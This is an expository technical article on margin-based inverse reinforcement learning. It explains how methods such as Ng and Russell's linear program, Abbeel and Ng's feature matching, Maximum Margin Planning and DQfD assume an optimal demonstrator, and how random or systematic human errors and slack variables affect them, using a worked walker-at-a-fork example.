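# The assumption of an optimal demonstrator in margin-based reward learning, and how it fails when people err

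## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each state or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behaviour of a person or agent, called the demonstrator, and tries to infer the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate the field to the economists' notion of revealed preference, which also involves inferring what people want from their choices.

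Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". This assumes that people act optimally, which is often false. Margin-based methods grew out of that formulation and kept the assumption. They look for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beats every alternative by a set amount.

Inverse reinforcement learning is mostly applied to tasks that people can do but cannot easily score. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a project in which researchers used recordings of a skilled helicopter pilot to infer the pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, then used the resulting reward to train a remote-controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres. Other groups have predicted taxi routes and pedestrians' movements.

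### States, actions and values

Most of this work models the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The transition function gives the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The discount factor shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it.

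For example, suppose a hungry walker stands at a fork. One path leads in one step to a snack worth 4 to the walker, and the other leads in three steps to a meal worth 10. The states are the fork, the snack, the meal, two stretches of path on the way to the meal, and a resting place where the walker stays forever after eating. Only the snack and the meal carry reward. The walker's only decision is which path to take, each path always leads to the same place, and the discount factor is 0.9.

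A policy π is a rule that says which action the agent takes in each state. Its value is the discounted reward it brings in on average:

$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$. The walker is at the fork at step 0. The snack, reached at step 1, is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and the meal, reached at step 3, is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, so the meal is better by 3.69.

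Often one wants the value of a single action, not of a whole policy. The quantity $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible from then on:

$$Q^{*}(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^{*}(s',a')$$

where $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of landing in $s'$. One can solve this for the walker by going backwards from the meal. Being at the meal is worth 10, one step before it 9, two steps before it 8.1, and taking the far path from the fork 7.29. An action is optimal if no other action in that state has a higher $Q^*$, and a policy is optimal if it only ever takes optimal actions. The suboptimality, or regret, of a policy is the value of the best policy minus its own value, which for a walker who takes the snack is 3.69.

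Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), treat the demonstrator as trying to maximise a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, $R(s) = w_1\phi_1(s) + \dots + w_k\phi_k(s)$. Their motivating example is driving, where the considerations are easy to name but it is hard to write down how to trade them off. For the walker, the first feature is 1 at the snack and 0 elsewhere, the second is 1 at the meal and 0 elsewhere, and the weights are 4 and 10. Adding up each feature along a path, with the usual discounting, gives the path's feature counts, which are (0.9, 0) for the near path and (0, 0.729) for the far one. Multiplying these counts by the weights and summing recovers the values 3.6 and 7.29.

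This split is convenient because the counts depend only on the behaviour and the environment. A learner can therefore estimate them from recordings, which leaves only a short list of weights unknown. But if the demonstrator cares about something that no feature measures, no choice of weights will express it.

### Why look for a reward at all

In the inverse problem, the learner has the decision process without its reward function, and either the demonstrator's policy or, more realistically, a finite set of recorded trajectories (sequences of states and actions). The task is to find the reward function that best explains the demonstrator's behavior.

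A simpler alternative to inferring a reward is to copy the behaviour directly. This is called behaviour cloning, and it fits a function from states to actions by ordinary supervised learning. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches using a robot that must cross a city quickly after seeing a person's routes. A cloned policy might contain "turn right at this intersection" and offer no guidance at intersections the person never visited. A learner that has inferred the person's preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets that appear in no recording. Cloning also suffers from covariate shift, in which small errors carry the robot into situations that the demonstrations do not cover, where it makes larger errors.

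The walker example shows the same thing. Suppose somebody moves the meal to ten steps from the fork. Its value at the fork drops to 0.9¹⁰ × 10, about 3.49, which is less than the snack's 3.6. The copied rule "take the far path" is now wrong, but a learner that has learned the reward can recalculate the values and turn towards the snack.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, add two more reasons for preferring a reward: the system may have to outperform the person it learned from, and people may need to interpret what it has learned. The first reason is awkward for any method that assumes the demonstrator is already optimal. If the person already acts as well as possible by their own standards, the system can improve on them only in situations they never faced, or by carrying out actions they were physically unable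 to perform.

How much a wrong reward matters depends on what the reward is used for. Skalse and Abate point out that if the goal is only good imitation, the inferred reward doesn't have to match the demonstrator's real intentions, as long as it helps the imitation. The match matters a great deal when the goal is to learn what a person prefers, perhaps in order to act on that person's behalf.

### Two unknowns behind every action

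A demonstrator's behaviour depends on both their reward function and how they turn it into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann call the second part the planner. Formally, a planner $p$ is a function that takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. An observer sees only the policy, not the reward function, which represents what the person wants, or the planner, which includes their skill, biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs.

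A chess player who leaves a queen undefended may be a weak player trying to win or a strong player trying to lose, such as a parent playing a small child. These explanations assume different levels of skill and opposite rewards, but they predict the same move. An observer with enough context can usually tell them apart, but that context includes many prior beliefs about parents. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without some such outside assumption, even perfect knowledge of the policy does not determine the reward.

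A learner needs only the reward, but it cannot infer the reward from behaviour without assuming something about the planner, so every IRL method fixes the planner in advance or restricts it to a narrow family. Skalse and Abate call this choice the behavioural model. They find that most current algorithms use one of three: the demonstrator is optimal; the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, which means it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times the action's value; or the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping behaviour random.

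Optimality is the simplest of these assumptions. It has no parameter to tune, and it implies that no other action available in a state had a higher $Q^*$ than the one observed. To be optimal, the demonstrator must have the right beliefs about where each action leads, discount the future at the rate the learner assumes, and never choose an action by mistake. Gammelli and colleagues state the requirement more loosely, as behaviour that is "optimal, or at least good", and much depends on how far from optimal "at least good" behaviour can be.

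Nobody in the field thinks people are literally optimal demonstrators. Skalse and Abate remark that a full account of how human preferences produce behaviour would settle many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. Any tractable model will therefore be misspecified, meaning that it differs from how the demonstrator actually chooses, and the kind of difference is what matters.

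### Slips and habits

Some mistakes are random and vary from one occasion to the next. A typist aiming for one key sometimes hits the key to its left and sometimes the key to its right. Over a long record these errors average out, in the sense that the typist still hits the intended key most often.

Other mistakes are systematic, meaning that they recur in the same direction whenever the same situation comes up. For example, a commuter who believes that the walk to the station takes ten minutes, when it takes fifteen, might miss the train every morning. Watching for more mornings would only add more missed trains, and an observer who assumed that the commuter was optimal might conclude that the commuter wants to miss the train.

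A walker at the fork can make either kind of error. One who wants the meal but daydreams, and so strays onto the near path one evening in ten, makes a random error. One who wants the same things but never looks more than one step ahead takes the snack every evening. Each time either walker ends up with the snack, they lose 3.69 by their own reward. But after a hundred evenings, the first walker has eaten about ninety meals and the second a hundred snacks. *Human irrationality* (2021) includes a demonstrator much like the second walker, in a grid world with a hole in the floor. This short-sighted demonstrator heads for the smaller reward whenever it is worth anything, while the rational one always detours around the hole towards the larger reward.

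Armstrong and Mindermann, drawing on Tversky and Kahneman's work on judgement, stress that human departures from rationality are often systematic. Their examples include loss aversion and preferences that change as a date draws near. Systematic errors are not always easy to distinguish from random ones in data. If a person chooses badly only when tired, their choices will look erratic in a record that leaves out the time of day, but regular in one that includes it.

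### What a perfect demonstrator still leaves open

Even if the demonstrator is optimal and the learner sees the entire policy, the reward is not identifiable, meaning that unlimited data of this kind would not determine it uniquely.

The most extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then has the same value, so every policy is optimal, and the reward is consistent with anything the demonstrator does.

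Rescaling is a milder problem. Doubling the walker's rewards to 8 and 20 makes the two paths worth 7.2 and 14.58, so the far path is still the right one. Adding 1 to the reward of every state, including the resting place, adds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to the value of each path, which also leaves the choice unchanged. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this ambiguity as harmless because it does not alter the order of preference. But doubling the rewards widens the gap between the paths from 3.69 to 7.38, so a method that requires a gap of fixed size has to set the scale in some other way.

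A less obvious freedom is potential shaping, which adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where Φ is any function of the state. Along any path the additions cancel except for one term that depends only on the starting state, so they change every policy's value by the same amount. For the walker, this could mean a bonus of 4.5 for the first step onto the far path and a penalty of 5 for the second. The penalty comes one step later, so a discount of 0.9 reduces it to 4.5, which cancels the bonus and leaves the paths' values at 3.6 and 7.29.

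Watching an optimal demonstrator also reveals little about how they rank the options they don't choose. A diner who always orders the fish hasn't shown whether she prefers lamb to soup. Skalse and Abate prove that, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions, there are always rewards that have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently.

None of this does any harm while the learner stays in the environment where it learned and only wants the best policy there. It can do harm when the reward is used in a new setting, which was the main reason for learning a reward. Suppose a planner that discounts at 0.5 uses the shaped reward with its bonus and charge. Under the original reward, the snack is now the better choice, at 2 against 1.25 for the meal. Under the shaped reward, the far path is worth 3.25, because the bonus of 4.5 outweighs the charge, which has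 shrunk to 2.5. The two rewards were indistinguishable at 0.9 but lead to opposite paths at 0.5. Skalse and Abate show that, for all three standard behavioural models, changing the transition function, or changing the discount factor in any environment where actions make a difference, removes the guarantee that the learned reward still has the right optimal policies. A particular learned reward may still transfer perfectly well.

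Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Amin and Singh in which watching an optimal demonstrator across a class of environments that covers all possible transition dynamics removes the ambiguity about the reward, apart from harmless constants and scale. This depends on the demonstrator being optimal in every environment.

Because so many rewards are equivalent, the numerical distance between a learned reward and the true one is a poor measure of success. Arora and Doshi recommend computing the policy that the learned reward leads to and measuring how much value it loses under the true reward. This requires knowing the true reward, so it works in experiments but not with real people.

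A learner must still return a single nonzero reward. Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward that makes the observed policy optimal and separates it as widely as possible from other policies.

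## How a margin loss treats the observed action as the best one

Margin-based methods write the assumption of an optimal demonstrator as a set of inequalities. A reward is acceptable only if it gives what the demonstrator did a higher value than each alternative. The methods differ in whether they compare single actions, whole policies or a short list of candidates, and in how much higher the demonstrator's value must be.

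### The condition for optimality, and the widest lead

In the simplest case, the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy $\pi$ and how the environment works. Let $T^{a}$ be the matrix of transition probabilities between states under action $a$, $T^{\pi}$ the same matrix under $\pi$, and $R$ the column vector of state rewards. The state values under $\pi$ satisfy $V = R + \gamma T^{\pi}V$, so $V = (I-\gamma T^{\pi})^{-1}R$.

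The current reward is the same for every action in a state, so, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, shows in a set of lecture slides, it drops out when one compares the values of two actions. For the demonstrator's action to be optimal, what remains must satisfy

$$(T^{\pi}-T^{a})(I-\gamma T^{\pi})^{-1}R \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

with one row for each state. Ng and Russell proved that the policy is optimal if and only if the reward satisfies this condition. For the walker, only the row for the fork matters. If $s$ is the reward at the snack, $m$ the reward at the meal, and everything else is zero, the row reads $0.81m - s \geq 0$. The true rewards of 4 and 10 pass with 4.1 to spare. Rewards of −10 and −5 also pass, and they describe somebody who hates both foods but hates the snack more.

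To choose among the many rewards that pass, Ng and Russell used a linear program. Dong and Wang (2024), in *Towards Generalized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give it as

$$\max_{R}\; \sum_{s}\min_{a\neq\pi(s)}\left\{\left(T^{\pi}(s)-T^{a}(s)\right)(I-\gamma T^{\pi})^{-1}R\right\}-\lambda\|R\|_{1}$$

subject to the optimality condition and to $|R(s)| \leq R_{\max}$. The expression in braces is the lead of the demonstrator's action over another action in state $s$, and the minimum picks out the next-best action. The program adds up these leads and makes the total as large as it can. The bound $R_{\max}$ stops the lead from growing forever, and the penalty λ favours rewards that are zero in most states.

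The method therefore assumes optimality in two places. The constraints require the demonstrator's action to be at least as good as every other action in every state. The objective also assumes that this action is better by as much as the bound allows, although the behaviour does not show how strongly the demonstrator preferred it.

The walker chose the meal. Suppose that only the snack and the meal may carry reward, the bound is 10 and there is no penalty. The program then gives the meal 10 and the snack −10, because lowering the snack's reward widens the lead just as raising the meal's does. With a penalty of 0.9, it gives the meal 0 and the snack −10. The snack is one step from the fork and the meal is three, so each point of reward changes the lead by 1 at the snack but by only 0.81 at the meal, which is less than the penalty of 0.9 per point.

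If the program can assign reward to any state, a penalty of 1.2 leaves only one nonzero reward, −10 at the resting place. The far path reaches the resting place two steps later than the near one, so under this reward the walker takes the long way round to delay resting. All of these answers reproduce the walker's choice.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later recast the problem as a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points by the widest possible gap. They prove that for $n$ states and $k$ actions, on the order of $n^2\log(nk)$ samples are enough to recover a reward that generates an optimal policy under the true transition probabilities. Their method assumes the policy it receives is optimal, so the bound gives the amount of data needed to explain that policy and doesn't measure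 whether the person chose well.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that Ng and Russell listed suboptimal behaviour among the important problems for later work. Dong and Wang divide this problem into three cases: the observer may record actions wrongly, the agent may choose noisily, or the behaviour may be strongly inconsistent with optimality. They warn that in all three cases, a method that assumes optimality can give drastically inconsistent estimates.

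### A margin over the policies found so far

Ng and Russell estimated the value of the demonstrator's behaviour by averaging over recorded trajectories, and compared it with the values of a growing list of policies that the learner had generated. Abbeel and Ng developed this idea four years later and worded the assumption about the demonstrator more carefully, describing the demonstrator as "trying (without necessarily succeeding)" to maximise the reward. They suggest thinking of the demonstrator's policy as optimal but do not require it to be.

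Their algorithm works with feature counts. Let $\mu_E$ be the demonstrator's counts and $\mu_0, \dots, \mu_{i-1}$ the counts of the policies found so far. The learner starts from a random policy and then repeats two steps. It first looks for the weights under which the demonstrator leads all of those policies by the widest margin $t$:

$$\max_{w,\,t}\; t \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_E \geq w\cdot\mu_j + t \;\text{ for all } j<i, \qquad \|w\|_2\leq 1$$

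The learner then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. The margin $t$ shrinks as the list grows, and the learner stops when it falls below a tolerance ε. At that point, no choice of weights makes the demonstrator better than every policy on the list by more than ε.

Suppose the walker takes the far path and the learner's random first policy is the near path. Their counts differ by (−0.9, 0.729). The weights of length 1 that separate them most are about −0.78 for the snack and 0.63 for the meal, with a margin of 1.16. The best policy for these weights is the far path, which matches the demonstrator exactly, so the margin drops to zero and the search ends.

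Abbeel and Ng's guarantee concerns the policy, not the weights. If the learner's feature counts lie within ε of the demonstrator's, the values of the two policies differ by at most ε under every reward whose weights have absolute values summing to 1 or less. The demonstrator's true reward is one of these, so the learner does about as well on it as the demonstrator does. The argument doesn't assume that the demonstrator is optimal. It would also hold for a walker who wants the meal but always takes the snack. The learner would then take the snack too, and collect 3.6 when it could have had 7.29.

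Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm does not necessarily recover the true reward, even though they call the search for weights an inverse reinforcement learning step. Their experiments on a 128-by-128 grid used an optimal demonstrator, so the results do not show how the method behaves when the demonstrator tries to act optimally but fails.

### A margin that grows with the difference

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, compared the demonstration with every possible alternative at once, and required a larger margin over alternatives that differ more from it. They measured the difference with a loss $L(y)$, which is zero for the demonstrated path and grows as another path $y$ departs from it. For planning routes, one natural loss counts the states that $y$ visits and the demonstrator did not. They found that a smoothed version, which assigns less loss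 to nearby paths, worked somewhat better.

With one demonstration and no allowance for violations, the problem is

$$\min_{w}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_E \;\geq\; w\cdot\mu(y) + L(y) \;\text{ for every } y$$

Here $\mu(y)$ is the vector of feature counts for the alternative. The full method adds slack variables, which allow violations of the margin but penalize them. The margin rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward would give all actions the same score and the margin requires a positive difference. Choosing the smallest weights then fixes the scale of the reward, which would otherwise be arbitrary.

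A learner cannot list every path, so it uses an ordinary planner to check the constraints. It adds the loss to the current reward, which raises the scores of paths that deviate from the demonstration, and the planner finds the path with the highest total. If the demonstrated path scores at least as high as that path, every constraint holds.

For a walker who takes the far path, the only alternative is the near path, which visits one state that the demonstrator did not, the snack. The loss is 1, and the single constraint is

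$$0.729m - 0.9s \geq 1$$

The smallest weights that satisfy the margin constraint are the difference in feature counts, (−0.9, 0.729), divided by its squared length, 1.341. This gives the snack a weight of about −0.67 and the meal about 0.54. The near path is then worth about −0.60 and the far path about 0.40, so the learner reproduces the choice with a gap of exactly 1.

The learned reward makes the snack something to avoid, although the walker likes it. The true reward also satisfies the margin, with weights of 1.08 on the snack and 2.71 on the meal when it is scaled down until the gap between the paths is exactly 1. But these weights have a length of 2.92, against 0.86 for the learned ones, so the learner selects the reward that includes the dislike. Lowering the snack's weight as well as raising the meal's creates the gap with a shorter set of weights than raising the meal's alone. The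 snack gets the larger weight in magnitude because it is nearer, so a unit of weight there changes the gap more.

This error also affects the learner's choices in other situations. At a fork between the snack and an empty clearing, the walker will take the snack, while the learner will head for the clearing. If the meal is moved to ten steps away, the walker will switch to the snack. The learner will keep walking to the meal, because its learned weights value the distant meal at 0.19 and the snack at −0.60. It would do the same if it had only copied the walker's observed behaviour.

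Ratliff and colleagues describe ways to add prior knowledge, such as restricting the signs of the weights or starting from a prior guess instead of zero. If the designer rules out negative weights, the snack gets 0 and the meal 1.37. This removes the inferred dislike of the snack, but it relies on the designer's knowledge of the walker, and the learner still gives the snack no value. A second demonstration helps more. If the walker also chooses the snack over the clearing, and the margin is again 1, the smallest weights become 1.11 for the snack and 2.74 for the meal.

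The size of the margin also depends on the designer's choice of loss, not on how strongly the person prefers the chosen path. If the walker had taken the near path, the far path would include three states that the walker did not visit, so the required lead would be 3. The learned weights would then be 2.01 for the snack and −1.63 for the meal, three times as large in magnitude as those for the walker who chose the meal, even though each walker made a single choice at the same fork.

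### Margins on action values

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Q-Learning from Demonstrations*, applied a margin to the values of actions instead of to a reward. Their system plays Atari games with a neural network that estimates $Q(s,a)$ for every action from an image of the screen. It first trains only on recordings of human play, and one of the four terms in its training loss is

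$$J_E(Q) = \max_{a}\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_E,a)\right] - Q(s,a_E)$$

where $a_E$ is the action the player took and the margin $l$ is zero for that action and positive for the others. The term is zero only if the player's action beats every other action by at least the margin.

The recordings cover a small part of each game, and most actions in most situations never appear in them, so the network's estimates for those actions are arbitrary. Ordinary Q-learning moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the highest estimate in the next state. If it were trained only on the recordings, it would pick out the arbitrary estimates that happened to be high and spread them to other states. The margin term prevents this by pushing the estimates for untried actions below the estimate for the action the player took.

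A margin loss treats the observed action as the best one whether or not the player was right. The walker's correct values are 7.29 for the far path and 3.6 for the near one. With a margin of 1, the loss term is zero if the recording shows the far path. If it shows the near path, the term is 7.29 + 1 − 3.6 = 4.69, and training pushes the network away from values that were already correct.

An optimal choice can still incur a penalty. With the meal ten steps away, the near path is the right choice at 3.6 against 3.49, but its lead of 0.11 is smaller than the margin, so the term is 0.89. *Maximum Margin Planning* avoids this because it can scale up the whole reward until the gap is wide enough. In the Atari system, the game's own rewards fix the scale, so an action avoids the penalty only if it beats every alternative by at least the margin.

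*Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (2018) describes this system as assuming near-optimal demonstrations. That assumption does less damage here than it would in IRL, because the system also receives the game's real rewards, which can correct it. An IRL learner has to infer the reward from behaviour, so it has no such independent signal. After the first phase, the network plays for itself, and the margin term applies only to the recordings. Hester and colleagues report that the system achieved a higher mean score than pure imitation in 39 of 42 games and surpassed the best human demonstration in 14.

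### How much has to be optimal

The Atari loss applies to each recorded action separately, so the assumption holds only if the demonstrator gets every recorded action right. If a player makes one careless move in a game of several thousand, the loss treats that move as the best one available in that situation, even if the player went on to win.

Ng and Russell's condition applies to the whole policy, including what the demonstrator would do in states they never reach. A chess player who plays perfectly but would blunder in a position that perfect play avoids does not satisfy it. *Maximum Margin Planning* can work from a recorded path. The constraint then applies only to the path as a whole, but it requires that path to earn more reward than every other path through the environment, and there may be an enormous number of these. A taxi driver whose route is one per cent longer than the shortest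 has driven well by most standards. If the driver cares only about distance, the true reward still violates the constraint, because a shorter route exists.

Abbeel and Ng's search for weights requires only that the demonstrator be better than the policies found so far, which can be true of a poor demonstrator. Suppose the fork has a third path, to the clearing, and the walker wants the meal but always takes the snack. If the learner's random first policy goes to the clearing, the widest margin comes from a weight of 1 on the snack and 0 on the meal. The best policy for these weights takes the snack, as the demonstrator does, so the search ends. The learner has inferred that the snack is better than nothing, which is true of this walker. If the random first policy had gone to the meal, the learner would have inferred a weight of −0.63 for the meal, which is wrong because the walker wants it.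 The weaker assumption is easier to satisfy, but the learner's conclusions then depend on which policies the demonstrator happens to be compared with.

### Mimicry and recovery

Ratliff and colleagues respond to the charge that their assumptions are unrealistic by saying that they never set out to find the demonstrator's reward. They consider matching feature counts suited to cases where one believes that an agent is acting near-optimally in a Markov decision process (MDP). Their own method aims to mimic the output behaviour and is "agnostic about a real underlying MDP or reward function". They liken this difference to the one between generative learning, which models how the data came about, and discriminative learning, which only has to give the right output for each input. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, likewise defines the aim of imitation learning as improving performance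 by mimicking a teacher's decisions.

The 2006 experiments fit this description. In one of them, Ratliff and colleagues trained a route planner on a satellite image with a single example path. In a separate region, the planner then kept to roads if the example had followed a road, and to the trees if the example had stayed among them. The learned costs were a way to make the planner behave as its designer wished, so it would make little sense to ask which of the two cost maps was true.

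A second experiment, on laser-range data, compared the method with a classifier that predicts the next step directly. The classifier was right about 70 to 85 per cent of the time but produced poor routes. Hand-labelled costs also did worse than the margin method, although the trainer who labelled them had already seen the cost maps it learned. These results are good evidence that margin methods work for imitating routes.

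Other researchers describe the method differently. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) lists it among the methods that assume "an expert behaving optimally with respect to an unknown cost function". The disagreement is partly about what "optimal" refers to. Every margin method looks for a reward under which the demonstration is optimal, and *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines IRL by this property. Whenever the constraints hold, the demonstration is optimal under the learned reward by construction. This becomes a claim about the demonstrator only when someone interprets the learned reward as what the demonstrator wanted. That interpretation is wrong if the demonstrator chose badly by their own standards, though the learner can still mimic what they did.

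So the defence works as long as the learned weights are judged by how well they mimic the walker. A robot that has learned −0.67 for the snack and 0.54 for the meal will follow the walker to the meal, and the negative weight does no harm unless the robot belongs to the walker and throws away the snacks. The defence is also weaker on unfamiliar ground. Ratliff and colleagues wanted their learner to extrapolate to new maps and goals, but at the fork between the snack and the clearing, the learned weights fail even to mimic the walker. Whether a new map causes this kind of failure depends on how well the demonstrations covered the relevant trade-offs.

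Lindner and colleagues describe a case where the reading fails even though the demonstrator makes no mistake, because the learner assumes that the demonstrator faces no constraint. Suppose the walker likes the snack best, but a doctor allows it on at most half of all evenings on average. The best the walker can do is toss a coin each evening. Without the doctor's limit, a reward makes the coin toss optimal only if it makes the two paths equally good, and then taking the snack every evening is optimal too. More generally, they prove that in some environments with such limits, every reward an IRL method could return has optimal policies that break the limits.

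### Language models as demonstrators

Researchers now also apply margin methods to language models, here to recover a reward. Developers often tune a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that score highly on a reward that represents people's preferences. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to use a tuned model's outputs to infer what reward it learned. They describe maximum-margin IRL as based on the idea that the demonstrator should outperform all alternatives "under the true reward function", which is a stronger claim than the one Ratliff and colleagues made.

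Patel and colleagues tuned several small models, of 135 to 410 million parameters, to produce less toxic text, and these tuned models serve as the demonstrators. The researchers gave each tuned model and its untuned original the same prompts and collected 20,000 pairs of completions per model family. In every pair, the tuned model's completion counts as the correct choice. The basic loss for a pair is $\max(0, M-\Delta)$, where Δ is the learned reward of the tuned completion minus that of the original one, and the margin $M$ is 0.8. The tuned completion has to score higher than only one alternative per prompt, which is far less than *Maximum Margin Planning* requires, but it has to do so in every pair.

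Models tuned to produce less toxic text may not be optimal demonstrators of low toxicity. A tuned model can produce a more toxic completion than its original on some prompts, and the loss then favors a reward that ranks the more toxic completion higher. The tuning also penalized straying too far from the original model, so one would not expect the tuned models to be optimal for low toxicity alone.

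The method is new in how it treats failures, Patel and colleagues' term for pairs that the learned reward misranks or scores almost equally. Their failure-aware version requires a larger margin on these pairs. They prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of feasible rewards, and argue that this reduces the ambiguity of IRL. But a smaller set is an improvement only if it still contains the true reward. When the tuned model produced the worse text in a pair, the true reward scores that text lower, so requiring a larger margin in its favor moves the learner further from the true reward. Patel and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that their test for failures may count an ambiguous preference as an error.

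Patel and colleagues could check the result because they knew the reward used in tuning, which came from a toxicity classifier. They measured the distance between the learned scores and the classifier's after removing differences of scale and shift. With ordinary maximum-margin IRL, the distance was 0.686. When their method used its own margins to find failures, the distance rose to 0.850, although its F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, improved from 0.747 to 0.770. When it used true toxicity labels instead, the distance fell slightly, to 0.669. They write that the version without labels had the lowest distance, but their table shows the lowest distance for a version with labels.

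The failure-aware rewards were still useful for training. Models newly tuned on them produced toxic text about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for standard IRL rewards and 4 per cent for the original classifier. Without outside labels, the method became better at classifying outputs, but its scores moved further from the reward used to tune the original model.

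## What random mistakes do to a margin learner, and what slack repairs

Hard margin constraints break down as soon as the demonstrator does two different things in the same situation. Suppose the walker wants the meal but daydreams, and over ten evenings at the same fork takes the far path eight times and the near path twice. Let $d$ be the learned lead of the meal, meaning the value of the far path minus the value of the near one:

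$$d = 0.729m - 0.9s$$

where $m$ and $s$ are the learned rewards of the meal and the snack. If the margin is 1 whichever path the walker takes, each of the eight evenings requires $d \geq 1$, and each of the other two requires $d \leq -1$. No reward does both.

Removing the margin doesn't help much. The constraints become $d \geq 0$ and $d \leq 0$, so $d$ must be zero. Only rewards that make the walker indifferent between the paths satisfy this, such as zero everywhere, or 0.81 for the snack and 1 for the meal. The true rewards of 4 and 10 give a lead of $d = 3.69$, so the two daydreams rule them out.

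Random errors don't average out over a long record, because the reward must satisfy every constraint. One slip in a thousand evenings rules out the true reward, just as five hundred would. More data therefore makes the problem worse, since it makes at least one slip more likely. This walker has about one chance in nine of getting through ten evenings without a slip, and about one in 70,000 of getting through fifty.

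Abbeel and Ng's search for weights has a similar problem, even though it averages the evenings into one set of feature counts before comparing anything. Once its list of policies contains both "always far" and "always near", the averaged behaviour has a margin of $-0.2d$ over the first and $0.8d$ over the second, so the largest margin it can have over both is zero. Gammelli and colleagues warn that this search can return weights of zero when the demonstrator is suboptimal, and they present slack as the remedy.

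### Putting a price on violations

Ratliff and colleagues gave each demonstration its own slack variable $\zeta_i$, an amount by which it may miss its margin, and charged for it in the objective. Their quadratic program for $n$ demonstrations is

$$\min_{w,\,\zeta}\; \tfrac{1}{2}\|w\|^2 + \frac{C}{n}\sum_{i}\beta_i\,\zeta_i^{\,q} \quad\text{subject to}\quad w\cdot\mu_i + \zeta_i \;\geq\; \max_{y}\left\{w\cdot\mu(y) + L_i(y)\right\} \;\text{ for every } i$$

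Here $\mu_i$ holds the feature counts of demonstration $i$, and $L_i(y)$ is the loss that sets the margin over an alternative path $y$. The constant $C$ determines how heavily slack is penalized. The exponent $q$ is 1 or 2, so the penalty is proportional to the violation or to its square. The weights $\beta_i$ allow for demonstrations of different lengths.

Slack costs something, so at the solution each $\zeta_i$ is exactly as large as the shortfall it has to cover:

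$$h_i(w) = \max_{y}\left\{w\cdot\mu(y)+L_i(y)\right\} - w\cdot\mu_i$$

The shortfall is never negative, as Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search*, a longer treatment of the same framework, point out. The demonstrated path is itself one of the paths in the maximum, and its loss is zero. Putting $h_i$ in place of $\zeta_i$ removes the constraints altogether and leaves a single function to minimise:

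$$c(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \beta_i\, h_i(w)^{q} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|w\|^2, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{C}$$

With $q=1$, the first term is the hinge loss, which is zero when a demonstration meets its margin and otherwise equals the shortfall. The second term, the regularisation, keeps the weights small.

This function is convex, so it has no false minima, but it has kinks where the best alternative path changes, and at a kink there is no gradient. Ratliff and colleagues therefore use a subgradient, which is the slope of any flat surface that touches the function at one point and never rises above it. One step of the method is

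$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q\,\beta_i\,h_i^{\,q-1}\left(\mu(y_i^{*})-\mu_i\right)+\lambda w, \qquad w \leftarrow P\left[w-\alpha g\right]$$

where $y_i^{*}$ is the path that attains the maximum in $h_i$, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $P$ moves the weights back into whatever range the designer allows. An ordinary planner finds $y_i^{*}$. The update then raises the reward of features that the demonstrator met more often than that path does, and lowers the reward of features the demonstrator met less often.

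Suppose the learner starts from zero weights with the walker's ten evenings, linear slack, a step size of 0.5 and negligible regularisation. On the eight meal evenings, the planner returns the near path, and the update raises $d$. On the two snack evenings, it returns the far path, and the update lowers $d$. Because there are more meal evenings, $d$ rises to 0.40, then 0.80, then 1.21. The meal evenings now meet their margin and no longer contribute to the update, so the snack evenings alone lower $d$ to 1.07 and then 0.94. The meal evenings then fall short of their margin and start raising $d$ again.

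With a fixed step size, $d$ hovers around 1. Ratliff and colleagues prove that fixed steps quickly reach a region around the minimum, while steps that shrink in proportion to $1/t$ reach the minimum itself, but more slowly. General-purpose software can also solve the quadratic program directly, but that is at least as hard as solving a linear program for the whole decision process, and on large maps the program may be too big to write down.

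### A majority vote

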